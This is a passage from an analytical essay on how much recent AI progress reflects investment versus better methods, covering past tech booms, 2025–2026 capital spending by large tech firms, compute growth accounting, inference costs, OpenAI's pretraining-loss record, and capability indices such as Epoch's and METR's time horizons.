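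The next boom was based on expert systems, programs like MYCIN. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose components for customers' orders, and by its own estimates saved tens of millions of dollars. Many companies followed. Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan's government spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. Britain launched its own £350 million programme a decade after the Lighthill report.

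The collapse began in 1987 in the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs, which was worth about half a billion dollars. Ordinary workstations had become good enough to replace them. Companies also found that large collections of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. But expert systems did narrow jobs well both before and after the boom, and banks went on using rules of the same kind to screen loans. Most of the money had paid for more copies of an existing method, so the boom made AI seem to advance much faster than it did.

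Speech recognition took longer to meet expectations. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s many researchers, himself included, thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. In public forecasts collected in 2005, Bill Gates variously predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream in 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini writes that meeting the expectations of that period took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

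The technology has a better record than the forecasts. In 1976 Harpy, a system built with American defence funding, could recognise sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words. By 1997 consumers could buy Dragon NaturallySpeaking and dictate to a home computer at normal speaking speed. In 2000 the Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon's maker for shares worth about $580 million. Lernout & Hauspie filed for bankruptcy protection within months, amid an accounting scandal, but Dragon's software still worked as well as before.

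Accuracy in transcribing telephone conversations then improved little for about a decade. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used deep neural networks to cut the error rate on one set of recordings from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on another set, about the same as that of professional transcribers. So a real technology can stall for ten years and then improve because of a new method rather than new investment in the old one. Extrapolating the progress of the 1990s or the stall of the 2000s would have given a wrong forecast for the years that followed.

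### Bubbles around technologies that worked

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost around two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same five years the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000. Companies opened the most new line in 1848, three years after share prices peaked, partly because shareholders had paid only a deposit on their shares and still owed the rest. Similarly, the Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people online rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

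The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from such cases in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s. In each, speculators invest heavily in new infrastructure until a crash, and then businesses spend decades learning to use that infrastructure. If AI follows this pattern, a crash would not be evidence against the technology.

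However, Perez chose technologies that had succeeded, so we cannot use her theory to predict whether a given boom will lead to a golden age. Expert systems also had a boom and a crash, but no comparable golden age followed.

The comparison with railways has another weakness, because track and tunnels last for decades and AI chips do not. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's statement that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If a crash came and businesses then took ten years to learn to use AI well, they could still use the buildings but would have to replace most of the machines.

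### What companies are spending now

The 2025 figures here for capital spending, which is what companies pay for buildings and equipment, come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Platformonomics, a blog by the investor Fitzgerald. Amazon's total is calculated from its cloud division's share. The forecasts come from the companies' guidance to investors.

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2025 | 2026, as forecast early in the year | 2026, as forecast in October |
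|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416 | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a lower total from Bloomberg of $359 billion for 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier. Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies acquire through certain leases, which may explain some of the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) called the spending a boom without a parallel this century, and forecasts have risen since. Not all of the money goes to AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company invested.

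SpaceX, which owns xAI, could spend another $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total for all five companies at up to $828 billion. All except Microsoft spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet had $73.3 billion left over after capital spending in 2025, but was $9.1 billion short in the third quarter of 2026.

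Revenue is growing very fast too, from a smaller base. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But it has also signed $630 billion in computing contracts, and Tully reports that it must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The $441 billion equals nine and a half years of revenue at the second quarter's rate of $11.6 billion a quarter.

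Some of this money returns to the companies it came from. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. These companies also resell Anthropic's models. In November 2025 Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips.

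Suppliers also funded their customers in the telecoms boom. Lucent, which made network equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a customer that went bankrupt in 2001. Deals like these make demand for equipment look stronger than it would if buyers paid from their own earnings.

Circular financing deals inflate Anthropic's own sales much less. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers there are mostly other businesses. Tully reports that 11,900 companies now pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Circular financing is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that the spending can last than to doubt that customers find the models useful.

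### The share fall of autumn 2026

A sharp fall in share prices looks like a natural experiment. If investment drives the appearance of progress, that appearance should falter when investors become nervous.

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026, then fell 2.9% on 30 October after the latest spending reports and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the index fell another 5.5% on 5 November, entering a correction (a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had already dropped by half or more since the October record. Yet new models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored higher in November.

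The higher scores that month are very weak evidence for either explanation, because both sides would have predicted them. Suppose a believer in lasting progress had given a 98% chance of higher scores, and a believer in the boom explanation 95%. The new scores would then favour lasting progress by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03.

The fall also had little to do with the quality of the models. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links it to local votes against data centres two days earlier. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to borrow. Share prices do not set budgets directly. A week before the fall, Amazon and Alphabet had told investors they would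 spend substantially more in 2027.

Even if companies cut their budgets, the effect on models will take time to appear, because much of the money is already committed. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, some of which run past 2031. Developers also need months to train a model and prepare it for release, so the models of November 2026 date from before the fall.

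Machines that companies have already bought will also keep working. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders invested about $250 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $730 billion in 2026, or roughly $1.4 trillion in three years. That running total more than doubled in 2026. If the companies halved their spending in 2027, to $365 billion, it would still grow by about a quarter, and servers with six-year lives would not start to drop out until 2030. A drastic cut would therefore slow the growth of computing power at first, and reduce the amount of computing power only much later.

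The first useful evidence will be how companies' actual spending in 2027 compares with what they promised in October 2026, along with any cancelled orders and equipment write-downs. The effect on models may not be visible before 2028. UBS estimates, according to Reuters, that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected to be added that year.

If those pauses happen, they will make a much better experiment than the share fall. Investors usually cut funding after disappointing results, so it is hard to tell whether the cuts slowed progress or slow progress caused the cuts. Voters who object to a data centre's demands on power and water are not reacting to the quality of a model. Researchers could compare developers that lost planned capacity with those that did not:

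**effect of lost capacity = change in pace at developers that lost it − change in pace at the others**

Researchers would need to measure the pace of progress on new tasks, with the same budget per answer before and after. If a law that slowed the training of large models took effect in the same period, it would spoil the comparison, because every developer would slow down at once.

### How much the boom can explain

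The best argument for the boom explanation accepts that the models have improved, but holds that they improved quickly because companies nearly tripled their spending in two years. On this view, people have mistaken the pace produced by this spending for the natural pace of the technology. In 2024 Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. *Big Tech's quarter in four charts* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) reports that returns still lagged behind the growth in spending in early 2026.

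That spending cannot keep tripling. Tripling twice more would take the four companies from $730 billion to about $6.6 trillion a year by 2030, more than six times what the United States now spends on defence. Forecasts already imply slower growth. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, up 37%, after growth of about 75% in 2026.

Pieraccini, in his history of speech recognition, warns that a method can reach its limits before it delivers what was promised. He expects other kinds of model to replace language models eventually. But he calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, and directs his criticism at beliefs that make the technology look more finished and "more economically settled than it is".

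The heads of the companies reply that customers want what they are building. Pichai told investors in February that AI spending was driving growth across Alphabet's business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and added, "We can fund this plan." *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand for AI in that month's results, alongside the enormous spending. Pichai and Jassy have an obvious interest in saying so, but investors without a company to defend can take a similar view. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that AI would transform the world in the long run, but that not every AI stock was necessarily priced correctly.

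Comparing the present boom with the expert systems boom gives a stronger reply. In the 1980s, investment mostly brought the existing abilities of expert systems to more offices. Now, models have gone from failing outsiders' tests to passing them within a year or two, including the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks. Extra releases, flattering reports and high valuations cannot produce that result. If investment produced it by paying for more computing power, the gain is real even if investors overpaid.

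This reply supports the view that the gains are real, but not that they will keep coming as fast. Meta conceded in October that its Muse models are "very compute-intensive to run", and said it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If developers can keep making improvements of that size, progress could stay fast after budgets stop tripling. Otherwise progress will slow as the sceptics predict, though they are wrong to doubt the gains already made.

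## Accounts of computing power: how much progress is bought

How fast AI would improve on a fixed budget depends on how much of its progress comes from better methods. Economists use a technique called growth accounting to work out how much of a country's growth comes from adding workers and machines and how much comes from using them better. AI researchers apply a version of it to computing power.

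### Dividing growth into shares

Anson Ho sets out the usual definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026:

**effective computing power = efficiency × physical computing power**

Efficiency is the factor by which new methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of last year's size is equivalent to one three times as large using last year's methods.

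Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates add up only as logarithms. As an illustration, suppose physical computing power grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective computing power grows 12-fold. Then

**share from computing power = ln 4 / ln 12 = 1.39 / 2.48 ≈ 56%**

The remaining 44% comes from efficiency. If developers stopped adding computing power but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would triple each year, and a gain that used to take one year would take about 27 months.

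A developer that never raised its budget could still increase its computing power by about half every year, because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The computing that chips provide per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which accounts for most of the difference (3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2).

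### How fast methods improve

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. As MIT CSAIL reports, the study found that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halved roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. It also concluded that larger amounts of computing had mattered more over that decade than better methods.

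Ho's newer estimate is much higher. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his answer could easily change. Published figures range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Unlike most of the older figures, his guess covers post-training, where developers have recently made many of their gains.

The next table combines these rates with Epoch AI's figures for training costs and chips.

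| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Share of growth from more money | Share from better chips and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 53% | 47% |
| 3-fold | Roughly the 2024 estimate | 46% | 54% |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 best guess | 32% | 68% |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's 2026 range | 23% | 77% |

The range is so wide because researchers have little data. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a line to them. Each line is based on only a handful of models, and one gives a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Another method is to build a statistical model of computing, capability and time, but this requires stronger assumptions. Ho once assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction,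 and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Estimates also depend on whether the models measured are catching up with earlier ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that had reached each level with the least computing so far. Developers who are catching up can train on the answers of a model that someone else has already paid to build. The estimate is therefore a better measure of how quickly the computing needed to copy a known ability falls than of how quickly anyone could produce a new one.

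Familiarity with benchmarks inflates all of these figures, because researchers use benchmarks to measure capability. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that was trained with about the same amount of computing power and scores far higher on MMLU. The difference implies that efficiency grew 2-fold to 5-fold a year. But in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, practice explained most of newer models' advantage on MMLU, so it probably explains some of this measured efficiency gain too.

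### Better data also costs money

Better methods include both better training data and cleverer algorithms, and the data seems to have mattered more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

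The two together come to 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below Ho's best guess. The experiment left out post-training and anything the leading companies keep secret. Its models were also tiny, and Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps large models less. They think better designs contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which isn't measured as efficiency.

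Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. A growth account that counts only chips as spending will attribute the progress this money buys to efficiency. If investors cut all budgets, not just those for chips, some of the progress attributed to efficiency would also be lost.

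### Methods that pay off only at scale

The 44% in the illustration holds only if methods would keep improving after computing power stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate that algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then removed important innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. These innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others they found in the literature explained less than another 10-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

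Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the training run. Ho describes their comparison of a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger, so its advantage grew about fourfold without any improvement to the design.

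If a power law is fitted to those two points, the transformer's advantage grows as computing power raised to the power 0.42. If computing power grows 4-fold a year, as in the illustration, measured efficiency then rises 1.8-fold a year without any new ideas. That would leave 1.7-fold of the 3-fold gain for real improvements in method. The share of growth that would continue if computing power were frozen would then drop from 44% to about 21%.

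This is close to a worst case. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³, a hundred thousand times further, and compared against a design that developers abandoned years ago, both of which make the effect look large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier, and illustrates why that matters with invented numbers. A company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations for its 2026 model and would have needed 10²⁶ to match it with its 2025 methods, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. On a run of the 2025 size, the new methods give a 2.5-fold gain, so scale has inflated the figure, but not by much. Companies could settle this by publishing both numbers, as Davidson asks.

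Finding new methods also takes computing power. If an idea helps only in large runs, small experiments will not reveal its benefit, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run only a few large ones. Ho calls this argument suggestive and the evidence for it shaky. AI systems that do some of the research might waste fewer experiments.

GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, though it was trained with less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model. So a developer can make progress without a bigger final training run. The example doesn't show that it could do so without more computing power for experiments, because OpenAI was expanding its supply of chips the whole time.

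### Spending more on each answer

Growth accounts of training leave out the computing power used to run the model. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise scores, but with diminishing returns. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four. The first round took 1.8 attempts per solved task. Retrying each failed task up to three times would add an average of at most 1.3 attempts per task and solve another 12.8% of all tasks, which is up to about ten attempts for each extra solution.

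Charts show exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, but they leave out the price of the attempts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this price has been rising exponentially too, and that the hourly cost of some models is already close to that of a human worker. If so, some of the progress on the charts was bought at a price few customers would pay.

The relevant quantity is

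**hourly cost = price of the attempt / hours a person would need**

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether costs double faster than task lengths. The length of task that models complete half the time has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. If the price of an attempt at such a task rises 5-fold in that year, the hourly cost halves and Ord's worry weakens, but if it rises 20-fold, the hourly cost doubles. A rise in total cost is not enough to support Ord, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

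A test with tight limits gives some indirect evidence of how much progress depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress, and on three of them progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Scores there kept rising at a constant rate even though the number of attempts was fixed. The speed-up on the other measures may therefore have depended on generous resources, though Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's kind of task.

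### The falling price of a given score

Ord's argument is about the newest abilities, but the price of an existing ability drops quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

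In their best-known example, the price fell faster than that, by roughly 80-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance typically drops 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

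Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall in price occurs because companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. In a comment under the article, Nils Lehr raised the opposite problem: AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of the customer's bill. If a price falls because a company accepts a bigger loss, the fall is not evidence of greater efficiency.

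*Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, avoids some of these problems and gives a lower estimate. It used only open models, which competing firms can offer, and divided out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that this left a gain of about 3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold gain from chips gives 4.5-fold, close to the 4.7-fold that Roodman and Bye found for older levels of performance. The studies cover different models and dates, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, 4- to 5-fold a year is a more cautious guess than 13-fold at how fast the underlying cost is falling.

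Familiarity with similar questions can also exaggerate the fall in prices. If 5 of a small, cheap model's 75 points on GPQA come from such practice, the fair comparison is with a cheap model that scores 80%, which will cost more. Prices have fallen fastest in mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year), where developers train hardest, and more slowly on game-based puzzles (7-fold to 10-fold). Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of even the slower fall.

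Newer and broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on its Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, about two months after Astra's launch. Training a model for any one of the index's tests would not be enough to produce this result. However, OpenAI had to build Astra first and may have used it to train the cheaper model.

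Ord and Roodman can both be right. Suppose a model first manages some job at $10,000 an attempt. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same job costs about $770 after one year and $59 after two. If it falls 4.7-fold a year, the job costs about $2,100 and then $450. The newest ability may therefore cost more every year, even though anyone willing to wait pays far less for it. If investment stopped, the next expensive record might not be set, but existing abilities would probably keep getting cheaper for a while.

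### The pretraining-loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To compute its loss, researchers take text that it has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and average the negative logarithms:

**loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)**

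**perplexity = e^loss**

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as a person calling a coin toss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in loss compound over a text, so a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability about 3 million times higher than GPT-4 does.

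Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tested the models on code from the company's own systems that it had kept out of their training data. The test has no question format for models to practise, and using more computation for longer reasoning does not lower the loss. But the figures come from OpenAI itself, and nobody outside the company can check the data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown, because each further multiplication of computing power reduces loss by less.

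The "seven times" figure is partly due to how flat the earlier period was. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, slightly more than the first line falls in over three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 then differed little, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

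gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this history explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research, and a large stock of unused computing power, within months. On this account the steep line is a one-time catch-up, and it should flatten. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to have proved it. The way to test it is to watch the next few models, or to look at a developer whose pre-training never stalled.

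Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for that. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the average loss rises even for an equally good model. That could hide some progress in 2024, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026. The small size of the test set, which OpenAI acknowledges, is a more general weakness, as is the choice of text, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily predicting other text better.

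The record cannot show how much of the progress came from spending and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as good evidence that pre-training still works, but wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that chart, a loss that falls seven times as fast could reflect much better methods or much bigger training runs.

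Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to set shared limits on AI. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. He objects that loss omits much of a model's ability, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Gaming is less of a concern for the figures already published, because no company was yet being held to them.

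*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index. The best score on that index has lately risen by 14 points a year, so the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the same effect in models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, index scores still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped, as it was for OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025.

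### How far computing power can grow

Epoch AI reports on its dashboard that the trends in training appear set to continue through 2030, but some of its figures give reason to doubt that they can continue for much longer. The computing power used in training runs grows 5-fold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The largest run's share of new chips therefore doubles every year. At that rate, a share of 5% today would reach 80% in four years, leaving little for customers or experiments.

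Developers can get around this for a time by training for longer. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. Going from four months to a year would give a one-time tripling of computing, equal to about eight months of growth at 5-fold a year. Very long runs also risk being obsolete when they finish, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from 2025, estimated that developers would reach even a three-year limit on runs around 2031, with a range of 2028 to 2039.

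A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, also takes about two years to build, so one started now will open around the end of 2028. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the rate of growth in training runs, though a developer can spread one run over several sites.

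Money may run out before chips or power do. If a leading training run costs about $500 million in computing and the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $75 billion after four years and more than $260 billion after five. Those sums are about a tenth and more than a third of what the four largest spenders are together investing in 2026.

If budgets stopped growing, the computing power used for training would grow about 1.5-fold a year through better chips, instead of 5-fold. Progress that now takes a year would then take about 22 months if methods improve 3-fold a year, or about 17 months if they improve 10-fold, which is Ho's best guess. Both figures are based on the assumption that research goes as well on a fixed budget as on a growing one, so the real delay would probably be longer.

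## Measures that span many tests: capability indices and task length

Single tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4 saturate too soon to measure how fast AI improves over several years. Some researchers therefore link many tests statistically, so that models from 2023 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Others measure each task by how long it takes a person, which gives the scale a familiar unit.

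### One scale from many tests

A capability index is one number per model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Its formula is the logistic curve introduced earlier, with a slope added:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

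Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so software searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but the gaps affect the estimates little as long as enough models took both older and newer tests.

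Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and three models. Only model B took both tests.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (oldest) | 27% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C (newest) | – | 73% |

We can set the old test's difficulty at 0. A score of 27% puts a model one unit below a test's difficulty, so A is at −1. A score of 88% puts a model two units above, so B is at 2. B is also one unit below the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 3. C is one unit above the new test, at 4. C is therefore five units ahead of A, although the two models have no test in common.

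C would score 98% on the old test, so that test could barely distinguish it from a much stronger model, but the new test can place it on the scale. Linking the tests therefore solves the problem of saturation and also shows how much capability has changed across successive tests. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They did not give their software the models' release dates.

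The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not mean GPT-5 is 15% better. But the index does help show how much of a model's gain on one test reflects broader improvement. GPT-6 Astra jumped to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, yet it is only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. On a test where scores rise with the index as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI, four points would lift a score from 40% to about 61%. Unless ARC-AGI-3 is more than ten times as steep as ARC-AGI, most of Astra's jump was specific to that test.

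The same method can link different editions of one index, such as the two editions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on which Meta's Muse Spark scored so differently. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a benchmark as a new test whenever its scores shift between editions, and places all the models on one scale. Within each edition, the models' order on that scale closely matches Artificial Analysis's own ranking, with rank correlations from 0.91 to 0.99.

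### What linking does not repair

Contamination in any test affects the index, and the links can spread the error to other models. Suppose leaked questions raised B's score on the old test from 73% to 88%. Without the leak, the index would place B at 1, the new test at 2 and C at 3. The leak helped only B, but it also moved C up by one unit. A leak on the new test has the opposite effect on C. If leaked questions had raised B's score there to 50%, the test would look easier than it is, and the index would place C at 3 instead of 4.

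Errors of this kind largely cancel if they are random, because dozens of models link each pair of tests. They add up if each generation of models has practised more on the older tests than the previous generation had. The experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt suggests this happened with MMLU and GSM8K.

The choice of tests matters too, because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their index values predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more programming tests would therefore raise the index values of Anthropic's models, even if no model changed.

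People do not fit on a single capability scale. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that one number cannot place people above these models on one test and below them on the other, and the post uses four skills instead. A single index can rank models against one another, but it is a poor guide to how close they are to human ability.

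Scores at the top of the scale are the least certain. Few models do well on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard those tests are. In the example, overestimating the new test's difficulty would make C look too capable. The index also does not account for what a model cost to train or run, so it cannot separate efficiency gains from gains from higher spending.

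### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scorable tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

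Kwa and colleagues first timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so that one very slow attempt would not dominate. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))**

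Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the index formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from timing the tasks rather than from the models' scores.

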